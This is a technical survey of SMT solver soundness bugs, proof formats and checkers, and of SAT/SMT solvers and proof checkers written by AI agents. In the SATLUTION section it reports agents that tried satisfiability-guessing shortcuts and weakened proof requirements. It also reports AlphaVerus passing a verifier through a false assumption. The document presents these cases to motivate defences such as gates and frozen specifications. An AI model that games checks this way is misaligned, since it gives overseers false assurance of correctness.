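A soundness bug makes a solver give the wrong verdict. A crash is less dangerous because it leaves the user with no answer rather than a false one. Solvers can also return an invalid model, meaning values that do not satisfy the formula.

Winterer and colleagues wrote OpFuzz, a 212-line program for testing solvers. It takes an existing formula, swaps operators for others that accept the same kinds of arguments (">" for "=", say), and compares two solvers' answers to the result. Between September 2019 and September 2020 it led to 819 confirmed bugs in z3 and CVC4, including 501 crashes, 102 invalid models and 184 soundness bugs. Of the soundness bugs, 157 were in z3 and 27 in CVC4, and 125 occurred with the solver's default settings. Before such testing campaigns began, people had reported fewer than 150 soundness bugs in z3 in more than three years.

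The 184 soundness bugs include both false "satisfiable" and false "unsatisfiable" answers, because OpFuzz records a bug whenever two solvers disagree. For example, z3 wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" for the formula 2a/a = a/a = 1, where a is a real number. If a is not zero, the formula requires 2 = 1. But SMT-LIB, the standard language for these formulas, lets division by zero take any value, so a = 0 is a solution if 0/0 is 1. Comparing solvers exposed this error because CVC4 did not make it too.

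The study also measured code coverage, the share of a solver's lines that the tests run. On 1,000 sampled formulas, OpFuzz's changes raised z3's coverage from 33.2% to only 33.5%. Coverage is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly someone has searched for bugs.

Other campaigns also found bugs, though fewer. *STORM*, the tool behind *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020), found 29 critical bugs in three mature solvers. *Once4All* (2025) used test generators written by a language model and reported 45 bugs, of which developers confirmed 43. Most were crashes, but four were soundness bugs, three in z3 and one in cvc5, and three of the z3 bugs had gone undetected for over six years. The campaigns differ too much in scale to show whether solvers are improving. A better sign of improvement comes from SMT-COMP, the field's annual competition, where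 the number of formulas on which solvers disagreed fell from 274 in 2021 to 18 in 2022, according to *CHC Model Validation with Proof Guarantees* (Otoni, Blicha and colleagues, 2023).

### What an SMT proof has to justify

The inequalities x + y ≤ 2, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 1 cannot all hold. To show this, an SMT solver first replaces them with Boolean variables p, q and r, and passes the clauses p, q and r to its internal SAT solver. The SAT solver has no access to the arithmetic, so it sets all three variables to true. The theory solver for arithmetic then finds that the inequalities contradict each other and returns the clause (not p or not q or not r). Such a clause is called a theory lemma. After the SAT solver adds it, unit propagation produces a conflict.

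A RUP checker can confirm that last step but would reject the lemma, because nothing in the clauses p, q and r prevents all three from being true. The lemma needs evidence from arithmetic:

| Inequality | Rewritten with ≤ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| x + y ≤ 2 | x + y ≤ 2 | 1 |
| x ≥ 2 | −x ≤ −2 | 1 |
| y ≥ 1 | −y ≤ −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 ≤ −1 | |

The certificate consists of the multipliers, which work like those for linear equations except that none may be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities over the real numbers contradict each other. Barbosa (2023), in *Challenges in SMT Proof Production and Checking for Arithmetic Reasoning*, explains that the algorithm most solvers use can compute them with minimal overhead, but z3 leaves them out of its proofs. When the proof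 assistant Isabelle checks arithmetic steps without multipliers, it spends most of its time searching for them, and sometimes fails.

Proofs about integers also need rounding steps. The inequalities 2x ≥ 1 and 2x ≤ 1 have the real solution x = 1/2, so no multipliers can produce a contradiction, yet no integer satisfies both. The proof has to round x ≥ 1/2 up to x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 1/2 down to x ≤ 0. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −1. The rounding rules are simple, but Barbosa reports that the solver veriT often gave no justification for its integer reasoning and that cvc5 sometimes gave none.

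Products of variables are harder still. One of cvc5's methods treats x·y as a single unknown and adds lemmas such as "if x > 0 and y < 0, then x·y < 0". Proving the general sign rule in the proof assistant Lean and writing a procedure to apply it took 250 lines. Another method rules out one region of possible values after another. In 2023 Barbosa judged that checking this method's proofs was not inherently simpler than solving the problem again, which defeats much of the purpose of a certificate.

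Theory lemmas are only part of the work. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) points out that a certificate must also justify what the solver does to the formula before the search starts:

- Solvers rewrite terms into simpler ones, and each rewrite has to preserve the meaning. Replacing 2a/a with 2 looks harmless, but it would remove the solution a = 0 from the formula that z3 got wrong.
- They introduce new symbols. If the formula states that some y has property P, the solver may name such a value k and continue with P(k). As with the abbreviations that DRAT permits, this is safe as long as k is really new.
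- They replace general statements with instances. From "f(n) > n for every n" a solver may derive f(3) > 3, and the checker only has to confirm the substitution.

According to Barbosa, instances cause few difficulties. Rewriting causes more, because a modern solver has hundreds of rewrite rules, which its developers keep changing to make it faster.

### Formats and checkers

A less detailed proof leaves more work to the checker, as with RUP and LRAT, and z3's format is an extreme case. Otoni and colleagues found that many z3 proofs were 50 bytes long and contained only the assertion "false", so checking one meant solving the problem again. They knew of no independent automatic checker for z3's proofs. Lachnitt, Fleury and colleagues add in *Improving the SMT Proof Reconstruction Pipeline in Isabelle/HOL* that the format has little documentation and known bugs that the developers do not plan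 to fix soon.

In LFSC, a format that the CVC solvers have long supported, the checker reads the permitted proof rules from a separate file. Developers can add rules without changing the checker, but a wrong rule would make the checker accept false proofs. cvc5's current native format works the same way. Its rules form the Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC), written in a language called Eunoia, and a C++ program called Ethos checks the proofs. In the tests reported by *Lean-SMT* (2025), Ethos verified 98% of the proofs. Tinelli's *Scalable Proof Production and Checking in SMT* presents cvc5's new proof language as one that other solvers could adopt by defining their own rules.

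Alethe began as veriT's format and has a fixed list of rules, 103 in the version that Lachnitt and colleagues used. Carcara, an independent checker written in Rust, can check Alethe proofs, but nobody has verified Carcara itself. The format allows gaps. A step labelled "hole" needs no justification, and another rule lets a solver state any true combination of integer inequalities without hints. In a sample proof from cvc5's *Proof format* documentation, two of the 28 steps are holes, one of which states that "d and d" equals "d". That equation is true, but rewriting bugs occur in steps of this kind, and a checker that skips them cannot find those bugs.

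Proof assistants can avoid trusting a separate checker by repeating each step through their own kernel:

| Proofs | Checked by | What the user must trust, besides the translation into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| LFSC | LFSC checker | The checker and its file of rules |
| CPC | Ethos | Ethos, its file of rules and any holes |
| Alethe | Carcara | Carcara and any holes |
| z3 or Alethe | Isabelle | Isabelle's kernel |
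| cvc5's proofs | Lean | Lean's kernel |

This takes longer, but on most problems Lean needed less than ten times as long as Ethos. Lachnitt and colleagues extended cvc5 to write Alethe proofs and tested it on 5,000 goals from Isabelle's libraries. With up to 1,024 additional facts per goal, cvc5 solved 2,924 problems and Isabelle reconstructed 2,906 of the proofs. veriT solved 2,607, and Isabelle reconstructed 2,560 of its proofs. Translating cvc5's proofs into Alethe added less than 1% to the total solving time but increased their average length from 110 lines to 270. Isabelle took an average of 1.3 seconds to reconstruct a cvc5 proof and a third of a second for a veriT proof, partly because Isabelle's developers had tuned it to veriT. In a separate test with ten seconds per goal, Isabelle could use veriT's proofs for 257 of 267 goals, cvc5's for 243 and z3's for 119.

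Barbosa, Reynolds and colleagues (2022) write in *Flexible Proof Production in an Industrial-Strength SMT Solver* that solvers used to have to switch off many crucial techniques to produce proofs, so the solver whose answers people could check was weaker than the one they wanted to use. Their redesign of cvc5 records some steps only in outline and fills in the details afterwards. They describe the overhead of producing proofs as acceptable and report detailed proofs for most of the solver's components.

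### A test of the whole chain

Otoni and colleagues tried these tools on constrained Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then so does this". Verifiers use them to describe programs with loops. The usual meaning of the answers is reversed here, since "satisfiable" means the program is safe. The evidence for safety is an invariant, the same kind of inductive property that certifies circuits in hardware model checking.

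In the paper's example, x starts at 0 or below, grows by 1 as long as it is below 5, and must never reach 10. The invariant is x ≤ 5. Checking it takes three queries, each of which asks an SMT solver for a counterexample:

1. Can x be at most 0 but greater than 5?
2. Can x be below 5 and x + 1 be greater than 5?
3. Can x be at most 5 and also at least 10?

All three formulas are unsatisfiable, but the second is unsatisfiable only because x is an integer (x = 4.5 would be a counterexample). Three finite proofs therefore establish a claim about every possible run of the program.

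The researchers ran three Horn solvers on 955 problems, turned the resulting invariants into 91,626 queries and gave these to five SMT solvers, with a minute for each run. They obtained about 385,000 proofs. The percentages of accepted proofs below combine the paper's separate results for each group of problems:

| Solver and format | "Unsatisfiable" answers with a proof | Checker | Proofs accepted |
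|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5, Alethe | 95.6% | Carcara | 48% |
| cvc5, LFSC | 99.3% | LFSC checker | 96% |
| SMTInterpol | 96.1% | Its own checker | over 99.9% |
| OpenSMT | 100% | TSWC | 100% |
| z3 | 99.8% | None available | – |
| veriT | 0% | – | – |

Carcara's low score came almost entirely from 44,282 proofs containing an annotation it could not read. OpenSMT's perfect score covers far fewer problems because it could not handle most of those with quantifiers ("for every" or "there is"). veriT produced no proofs because its proof mode did not support a construct that appeared in all the invariants. The largest proof was 699 MB.

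The study found nine bugs, four in the Horn solvers, three in the SMT solvers and two in the proof checkers. Six caused crashes, malformed output or reading errors. The other three led the Horn solvers Eldarica and Spacer to return invalid invariants and cvc5 to write 562 invalid Alethe proofs. None of these bugs shows that a verdict was wrong, since a program can be safe even if the solver returns an invalid invariant for it, and a formula can be unsatisfiable even if its proof contains an incorrect step. But a user who relied on the invalid evidence would have had no good reason to accept those verdicts.

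The competition for Horn solvers has since adopted part of this approach. CHC-COMP (2026) announced a stable track in which SMT solvers check the invariants, and mentioned around 20 tasks on which the competing solvers disagreed.

### Why proofs stayed optional

SAT solvers could converge on one proof format because almost every step they take adds or deletes a clause, and a single test can check most additions. SMT solvers reason about many kinds of data, each with its own algorithms, and their proofs reflect those differences. In 2016, *Extending SMTCoq, a Certified Checker for SMT (Extended Abstract)* observed that the field had agreed on a standard language for problems but not for proofs, and Lachnitt and colleagues later found that there was still no standard for proofs.

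Translating cvc5's proofs into Alethe showed how much effort it takes to share a format. cvc5 has a rule that derives B from A and "A implies B". Alethe has no such rule, so cvc5 must express the step as several smaller ones. For some arithmetic steps, the translation would have been so long that the researchers added new rules to Alethe instead. They also had to change the standard because a number such as 123 could be an integer or a real number depending on the problem. Isabelle already supported Alethe, but it expected proofs in the form veriT wrote them, which did not always match the standard.

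SMT-COMP has encouraged proofs since its first year but has never required them. In 2005 it offered recognition to solvers that produced proofs but called this ability "strictly optional". In 2022 it added an exhibition track for proofs, with no scores and no fixed definition of a valid proof. Bobot, Bromberger and Jonáš ended the track two years later and gave their reasons in *19th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2024)*. They had found no way to turn it into a real competition without unmanageable work for organisers or participants. They also needed time to analyse the data already collected, and the competition's new computers would have forced them to limit the size of proofs.

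None of the five tracks in the 2026 SMT solver competition asked for proofs. Under the rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026), the organisers compare each answer in the main track with the known one. If nobody knows the answer, they count whatever the solver replies as correct. They drop the formula only if two solvers disagree on it and neither has made an error on the formulas with known answers in that division (a group of related problems). A false "unsatisfiable" can therefore earn a point if no other reliable solver contradicts it.

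Other tracks require evidence, but the evidence for "satisfiable" is much stronger than the evidence for "unsatisfiable". To answer "satisfiable" in the model-validation track, a solver must supply values, which a program called Dolmen checks by substituting them into the formula. In the track for unsatisfiable formulas, the solver outputs a subset of the formula's conditions that contradict each other on their own. The organisers then run other solvers on this subset and accept it if more of them answer "unsatisfiable" than "satisfiable". They only count solvers that had no errors in that division, but these solvers can still share a bug.

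SMT-COMP penalises errors less harshly than the SAT Competition, which disqualifies a solver for one rejected proof. In SMT-COMP's overall ranking, a solver scores −2 for a division if it makes any error there, and at most 1 if it solves every problem, before the organisers weight the score by the division's size. They say this balances the demand for reliable solvers against the risk of stifling innovation. By their calculation, a solver that can answer every problem can expect to gain from entering as long as the probability of a soundness bug in each division is below about 33%.

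## Solvers and proof checkers written by AI agents

The SAT community introduced compulsory proofs to catch mistakes by human developers. When an AI agent writes a solver to raise a benchmark score, there is a further risk that the solver may guess "unsatisfiable" on hard formulas, since that answer is correct for many of them. In 2025 and 2026, researchers had agents write SAT solvers, an SMT solver and eventually proof checkers.

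### Seventy cycles behind a gate

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, presented SATLUTION, a system in which one Claude model plans changes to a SAT solver and another edits the code. The researchers gave the system five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition to start from and ran it for 70 cycles. In each cycle, the system tested the new version on that competition's 400 formulas, and the agents used the results to plan the next cycle.

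The researchers also wrote fixed rules for the agents. These required a DRAT proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer and forbade a solver to stop early on the basis of a prediction. A gate with two stages enforced the rules, and no version earned a reward for its performance until it had passed both:

1. The solver had to compile and to answer 115 easy formulas correctly without crashing.
2. The solver then ran on a larger set of past competition formulas with known answers. A program tested each satisfying assignment, and an external checker tested each DRAT proof. A single wrong answer or invalid proof was enough to reject the version.

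Over the whole process, four versions failed these tests of answers and proofs. Yu and colleagues give one figure for both kinds of failure, so it is unclear how many of the four falsely claimed that a formula was unsatisfiable. Another 11 versions crashed on some of the 400 formulas, and nine performed significantly worse than before.

In an earlier trial without the fixed rules, seven of 20 cycles failed and eight more produced much weaker solvers. The agents tried shortcuts that predicted satisfiability without finding a solution, and made edits that weakened the proof requirements. The trial was exploratory, so its failure rate is not directly comparable with that of the main run, but such shortcuts are to be expected from a system rewarded for its score. As a further precaution against them, the researchers withheld PAR-2, the score that decides the competition, until after cycle 33.

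The best version solved 347 formulas from the 2025 competition, none of which were used in its development. That year's winner solved 334 on the same machines. The paper reports no proof checks for this comparison. The checker examined proofs in the second stage of the gate, but for the 400 scoring formulas the paper describes only a comparison with known answers. The competition requires checked proofs, so 347 is not strictly a competition result.

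According to the paper, no version that passed the gate gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas. But comparing answers between solvers cannot confirm an answer that only the new solver has found, and a solver that beats all others is likely to find some. The competition runs did not include a proof check, but one would be easy to add, since a version had to write valid DRAT proofs to pass the gate.

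The project cost less than $20,000, most of it for 90,000 hours of processor time. Humans wrote the gate and the program that measured performance, and often had to step in when agents could not repair wrong answers or memory errors. In early experiments without the gate, a faulty version wasted at least an hour and a half before anyone noticed, and its results misled the agents in later cycles.

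### A good solver with few usable proofs

SATLUTION's agents started from solvers that already wrote proofs, so they only had to avoid breaking the proof output. In *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026), Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 wrote an SMT solver, including its proof output, with no human-written code. The solver uses the existing SAT solver CaDiCaL for the Boolean part of the search.

The solver handles equality with uninterpreted functions, which are assumed only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. For example, a = b and f(a) ≠ f(b) cannot both hold, whatever f is. With three minutes per problem, the agent's solver solved 7,468 benchmark problems, compared with 7,500 for z3 and 7,494 for cvc5.

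Early versions had serious bugs. One let the solver treat true and false as equal, which made it wrongly answer "unsatisfiable". The agent wrote a generator of random formulas and a script that compared its solver with an established one. Once it had a formula that exposed a bug, it could usually fix the bug by itself.

For each "unsatisfiable" answer, the solver was also supposed to write a proof for the proof assistant Lean. The proof stated each theory lemma as a small theorem, which a Lean procedure called grind had to prove automatically. A second procedure, bv_decide, then had to derive a contradiction from the lemmas and the original formula. This rarely worked:

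| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Lean accepted the proof | 285 |
| grind could not prove a step | 2,244 |
| Lean ran out of time | 1,314 |
| Lean reached its internal limit on work | 240 |
| Lean ran out of stack memory | 86 |

Lean accepted about 7% of the proofs. Janota and Olšák found no proof that was wrong, and a failed check does not mean that the solver's answer was wrong. But for the other 93%, the main evidence that the answers are right is that the solver agreed with other solvers in tests.

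Lean caused part of the problem. Some problems have thousands of assumptions, and when the agent put them all into one theorem, Lean had trouble even reading it. Splitting the file into separate statements helped. The agent also relied too much on the `grind` tactic, because it did not recognise which steps were easy enough for `grind` and which needed a more detailed proof.

A family of problems called equational diamonds shows the difficulty. Each problem is a chain of choices. The first choice is between x₀ = y₀ = x₁ and x₀ = z₀ = x₁, the second links x₁ to x₂ in the same way, and so on. The problem also requires the two ends of the chain to differ. Both options of the first choice make x₀ equal to x₁, and the same holds for every later link, so the ends must be equal and the problem has no solution. But equalities such as x₀ = x₁ do not appear in the formula, and a standard solver considers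 only equalities that do. It therefore has to try all 2^n combinations of choices for a chain of n links.

After a single prompt describing the problem, the agent invented a step that looks for equalities common to both options and adds them to the formula. The solver then solved these problems instantly. But the proof has to justify each added equality by deriving it from each option separately and combining the results. The agent kept using grind to do all of this at once, which failed, until the researchers wrote an example proof by hand. They describe proof output as probably the hardest task of the project.

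The agent's solver, like a SAT solver that writes LRAT hints, had the information it needed when it made each deduction. But someone has to work out which parts of that information the checker will need later, and the agent was much worse at this than at writing the solver.

### Two checkers for each kind of certificate

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Tobias Philipp, November 2026) describes proof checkers written by AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5. The agents also wrote machine-checked proofs that the checkers are sound. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or the proofs.

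The project was meant to remove a weakness in Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Verus translates a program and its specification into SMT queries and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. An agent rewarded for passing has a reason to look for queries that z3 gets wrong, or for an easier way to pass. In AlphaVerus, an earlier project, a model learned to get past the verifier by adding a false assumption, from which anything can be proved.

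For each certificate format, the agents first wrote a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle that defines what the formulas mean and which proof steps the checker may accept. They then proved in Isabelle that if the checker accepts a certificate, the claim is true. Isabelle generated the checker program from the definitions. This checker is slow, so other agents wrote a fast one in Rust and verified it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.

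The two checkers have separate code and separate proofs, and different tools verified them. If a user runs both, a false certificate goes undetected only if both checkers accept it. The format for bit-vectors and floating-point numbers has only the Isabelle checker.

Verifying the fast checkers with Verus meant relying on z3, the solver that the project set out not to trust. The agents therefore certified every answer that z3 had given during that verification. Both the Rust checker and an Isabelle checker, which does not depend on Verus or z3, accepted the answers. The Rust checker's approval alone would have been circular, because its own correctness proof relies on those answers.

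An agent that cannot prove its program correct might weaken the specification until the proof goes through. To prevent this, the system freezes each specification after a human checks that it expresses what was intended and reviewing agents look for counterexamples. The implementing agents can then report that a specification is unworkable, but the environment blocks them from editing the file. A frozen specification can still be wrong, since the review may miss errors.

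Each program comes with a trust manifest, a list of everything its verdicts still depend on. For these checkers, the list includes Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, most of Verus's translation, the parsers that read the input and the code that prints the verdict. z3 is not on the list for any certified query. A separate tool fails the build if the code contains an unproved assumption that the manifest omits.

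The arrangement reduced what a human had to read. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, while the specifications and their copies have about 5,100 lines. The Isabelle specification for LRAT has 26. No human read the parsers either, although they are part of the trusted base. For most of them, the project relied on tests and second implementations.

### Coverage and costs

z3's own proofs were not detailed enough to check, so the agents extended z3 to write certificates with LRAT-style hints and the multipliers that linear arithmetic needs. Where z3 cannot justify a step, it writes a hole, as some solvers do in the Alethe format. These checkers never skip a hole, however. If the final contradiction depends on one, they refuse to certify the answer.

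The system certified all 3,726 queries that Verus produced for 20 packages of code. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the bit-vector checker certified the other 16. The times below are from one laptop. The last column includes a check that Verus had written each query correctly:

| Code verified | Queries | Verus with z3 | Certifying the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-set checker | 1,944 | 75 s | 545 s |
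| SMT checker | 1,394 | 1,291 s | 743 s |
| LRAT checker | 195 | 18 s | 32 s |
| 17 example packages | 193 | 21 s | 26 s |
| Total | 3,726 | 1,405 s | 1,345 s |

In total, certification took about as long as verification, but for the answer-set checker it took seven times as long. The perfect score is also weak evidence about other programs, because the packages consisted of the three checkers and examples from within the project, and the agents had designed the certificate format to cover what such code needs.

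The answer-set checker is for solvers of answer-set programs, which describe a problem through rules such as "the door opens if there is a valid card, unless the alarm is on". An answer set is a collection of facts that obeys the rules and in which each fact can be derived from them without circular reasoning. People have used such programs to search for attacks on security protocols, where "no answer set" means that no attack exists within some bound. A solver may also report that an answer set is optimal, for example that a set of countermeasures is the cheapest. This implies that no better answer set exists, so the certificate contains a proof of that as well as the answer set.

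The agents modified the solver clingo to write these certificates, which made it about 16% slower. In 15,693 runs with supported settings, both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof. Clingo gave a negative answer in 8,861 of the runs, reporting that no answer set existed in 5,874 and that one was optimal in 2,987. In the other 6,832, it only found an answer set.

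The verified LRAT checker was as fast on one processor thread as lrat-trim, a fast unverified checker. With eight threads, it took 38% of lrat-trim's time. It was about eight times faster than cake_lpr, but unlike cake_lpr, it requires users to trust a compiler.

### Errors in three checkers and five solvers

Comparing established tools with the new checkers and other references exposed errors in both proof checkers and solvers. Three unverified checkers accepted "proofs" that satisfiable formulas were unsatisfiable:

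- lrat-check, which comes with DRAT-trim, could accept the empty clause even when its hints did not lead to a conflict, or when there were no hints at all. It thus accepted a refutation of (x or y) and (not x or y), which y = true satisfies. Someone had already reported this error and proposed a fix.
- lrat-trim 0.2.0 accepted a refutation of (x or not x) and (not x), which x = false satisfies. The proof used the first clause as if it forced x to be true. That clause is always true and forces nothing.
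- DRAT-trim followed a programming convention by which a number with a leading zero is in base eight, so it read −010 as −8. Given a formula that requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, it saw two contradictory demands on variable 8.

Four solvers also answered "unsatisfiable" for problems that have a solution:

| Solver | Problem | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| z3 | B contains 0, all its elements are in {0, 1, 2, 3}, and B ∪ B has four elements | B = {0, 1, 2, 3} |
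| Boolector | Define a new a as 5 and, at the same time, b as the old a. Can b be 0? | The old a is 0 |
| Bitwuzla 0.9.1 | A slightly more complex version of the same problem | The old a is 0 |
| clasp | A choice rule whose condition mentions one of the facts it can choose | Two answer sets |

The z3 and clasp errors occurred with default settings. clasp, the search engine inside clingo, could also report a wrong optimum. Clingo normally rewrites the rules that trigger the error before clasp reads them, so the error affects only programs written directly for clasp or generated by other tools. The fifth solver, Sundance, had a different kind of error.

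Philipp reported most of these errors to the developers on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the clasp developers had fixed theirs, and the z3 developers had closed all three reports, two of them with a fix. The latest Bitwuzla release already included a fix, and Boolector is no longer maintained.

### A valid proof of a different problem

Sundance is a new SMT solver that writes proofs. Like other SMT solvers, it reads a file of commands, some of which add conditions and some of which remove them again. One test file did the following:

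1. Start a temporary section.
2. Require x = 1.
3. End the section, which removes that condition.
4. Require x = 2.
5. Ask whether a solution exists.

The answer is yes, since only x = 2 still applies. Sundance ignored the commands that start and end the section, so it combined both conditions, answered "unsatisfiable" and wrote a proof. The verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, because x cannot be both 1 and 2, but the proof answered a different question from the one in the file.

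A soundness theorem for a checker guarantees that if the checker accepts certificate C for formula F, then F is unsatisfiable. This holds for any F, wherever it came from. Here Sundance supplied both C and F, so the theorem guaranteed only that Sundance's misreading of the file was unsatisfiable. For the theorem to apply to the user's question, the checker must get F from the original file, using a reader that does not depend on the solver. It must also reject any proof that relies on an assumption that is not in the question.

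The SMT checkers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* read the command file themselves and track which conditions are in force. A proof that uses any other condition can at best receive a separate verdict, "certified-relative", which means only that the listed assumptions contradict each other and never counts as a certification.

The DRAT-trim error shows that the code that reads the problem file belongs to the trusted base. DRAT-trim took the formula from the original file but misread a number, so it accepted a refutation of a different formula. The Lean proofs of LLM2SMT carry the same risk. The agent's solver writes the problem's conditions into the Lean file as axioms, and Lean confirms that these axioms contradict each other. If the solver copied a condition wrongly, Lean could not detect the error, so even the 285 accepted proofs depend on AI-written code that nobody has verified.

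The SMT query must also correctly express the user's question about the program, so the agents wrote a validator to check this. The validator recomputes each query from Verus's intermediate language, compares it with what Verus sent to z3, and passes that exact text on for certification.

The earlier translation, from Rust into the intermediate language, still has to be trusted, and it has errors. Philipp knows of three in the version of Verus the project used. Each lets a false claim about an ordinary program pass verification even though z3 answers its query correctly and the certificate is valid. These errors do not undermine the project's own certificates, because a checker that does not run Verus also accepted them all.

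### When the tests pass and the specification is wrong

To decide whether a query is correct, the validator needs a specification of what Verus's intermediate language means. The specification went through six independent reviews before it was frozen, and four of them rejected it. Each time, the validator's own tests had all passed.

The reviewers were also AI agents, but they worked separately from the agents that wrote the specification, and they had to produce concrete counterexamples. They found, among other flaws, that the specification allowed false axioms. In the fourth review, one reviewer constructed a false query that the whole system reported as both validated and certified. Two components divided the same text into symbols differently, so each approved a different reading of it. The developers made the components use the same rules and have since found no difference between their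 readings on two million artificial inputs.

An agent that writes tests for its own code tends to repeat its misunderstandings in them. The parser for bit-vector queries had passed all its tests, but when a reviewer deliberately made 18 changes to it, the tests missed 15. Three of the missed changes could have led to false certificates. One made the parser confuse "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Adding 101 tests made all 18 changes detectable.

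In a separate exercise, deliberate attacks failed against the verified checkers but succeeded against several of the surrounding tools that enforced the rules. Philipp fixed the gaps, but acknowledges that the exercise could reveal only the kinds of attack that someone had thought of.

All the agents ran models from one family, so separate reviews may still miss the same error. This risk matters less for the soundness proofs, because Isabelle and Verus check them by different methods, but the specifications and parsers have no comparable check.

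### Replaying an input and rechecking a proof

Kirsch is also mainly concerned with translation errors. Kirsch's system, hurdy-gurdy (July 2026), turns questions about programs into formulas for solvers. Claude agents wrote all of its code, and no human reviewed it for correctness.

In one example, the question is whether a C program can finish with the value 47 in a certain processor register. A compiler turns the program into RISC-V instructions, and further translations turn these into an SMT formula. If a solver finds a solution, hurdy-gurdy converts it back into an input, runs the compiled program on that input in an interpreter, and checks whether the register contains 47. If it does, the answer is yes, even if every translator and the solver are faulty. A fault outside the interpreter and the small amount of code around it can only cause the system to miss an input that works.

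Suppose the question is whether the register can contain 99, and the solver answers "unsatisfiable". Then there is no input on which to run the program to check the answer. If a translator left out one thing that the program can do, the formula might have no solution even though the program can reach 99. The answer can therefore be trusted only if every translation is faithful for all inputs and the solver is right. Even then, it covers only a limited number of program steps.

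hurdy-gurdy gathers evidence on both points. To test the translations, it uses two independently written routes from RISC-V code to a formula. The agents based one on the written processor manual and the other on the official formal model. On 78 questions about ten test programs, half of which had negative answers, the two routes always agreed with each other and with the expected result.

The system can check the solver's answer by obtaining a proof and running cake_lpr on it. One test problem was whether two numbers between 2 and 65,537 can have the product 2,147,483,647. They cannot, because that number is prime. The LRAT proof was 11.8 MB, and the whole process took about five seconds. With this check, users no longer have to trust the solver, but they still have to trust the translations and the step that converts binary arithmetic into clauses.

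Kirsch notes that if two routes agree, either both are correct or both are wrong in the same way. The second case occurred when the interpreter and one of the translators both treated multiplication as addition. The system's routine comparison of the two found no difference, and only a manual audit found the error. Replaying an input would not have exposed it either, because replay uses the same interpreter.

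In a later experiment, six such shared errors were deliberately inserted into both the interpreter and the translator. The routine comparison missed all six. The route based on the formal model exposed four, and an external simulator generated from that model exposed all six, but only after the tests were corrected. At first, one error escaped every check because it affected comparisons between positive and negative numbers, and the test programs compared only numbers of the same sign.

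### Proofs that a checker must reject

The most instructive failure in hurdy-gurdy was in the few lines of code that connected it to the proof checker DRAT-trim. DRAT-trim prints a status line containing "VERIFIED" if a proof is valid and "NOT VERIFIED" if it is not. The code searched for "VERIFIED", which appears in both, so it reported success even when DRAT-trim had rejected the proof.

Valid proofs could not have revealed this error, because the code gave the correct result for them. It came to light when the system submitted a fake refutation of a satisfiable formula, which had to fail, and the code reported success. The corrected code reads the exact status line, and the fake refutation is now a permanent test. The connection to cake_lpr needed similar care, because cake_lpr returns a normal exit status even when it rejects a proof.

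Anyone who relies on a checker should therefore also test it with a proof that it must reject, sent through the same connection as real proofs. Even a verified checker needs this test. In the work on the Rust checkers, a deliberately altered LRAT checker passed verification even though it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected, because the correctness proof did not yet cover the code that printed the result.

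A false proof for testing a checker is best written for a satisfiable formula, which has no valid refutation. Damaging one line of a valid proof is less reliable because the result may still be valid. On easy formulas, a checker that does its own unit propagation can reach the contradiction without the damaged line and is right to accept the proof.

Testing a checker with a single false proof may not be enough, since lrat-check rejected many invalid proofs but accepted those with a particular defect. The two LRAT checkers in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* rejected all of the roughly 3,200 cases they had to reject, out of 14,555 in total. Valid proofs belong in the tests too, because a checker that rejects everything also satisfies a soundness theorem.

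A search that keeps reporting "none" needs to be tested on a question whose answer is known to be yes. Some AI agents have done this without being told to. Kirsch gave eight questions to agents that could use the tool hurdy-gurdy and to agents that had to reason unaided. The agents with the tool answered all eight correctly, and three of them first tried it on a question with a known solution, to check that it could find a solution when one existed. The unaided agents got seven right. The question they missed was whether 1,676,656,651, which is prime, has two factors within a certain range. The unaided agent searched for the factors, found none, and then guessed that they existed, reasoning that people who write such puzzles usually plant a solution.

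## AI proofs of impossibility in mathematics

In 2026 AI systems settled many well-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Some answers were examples that anyone can test, and others were proofs that no example exists. Results from July and November show how much the work of checking them can differ.

### A map that sends three points to one

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume nearby. Where the determinant is not zero, points that lie close together have different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a second polynomial map undoes the first, so no two points, however far apart, have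 the same output.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a map in three variables that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and that the map came out of work by the AI system Claude Fable. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the whole map. Its third output is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second of these points, the third output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, as required, and the other values are nearly as easy to check.

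The claim that the determinant is −2 everywhere covers infinitely many points, but a single calculation proves it. The determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, with over a thousand coefficients besides the constant term, and multiplying it out shows that all of those coefficients are zero. Tao calls this an extremely quick verification of something that a brute-force search was very unlikely to find.

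### Ruling out every small circuit

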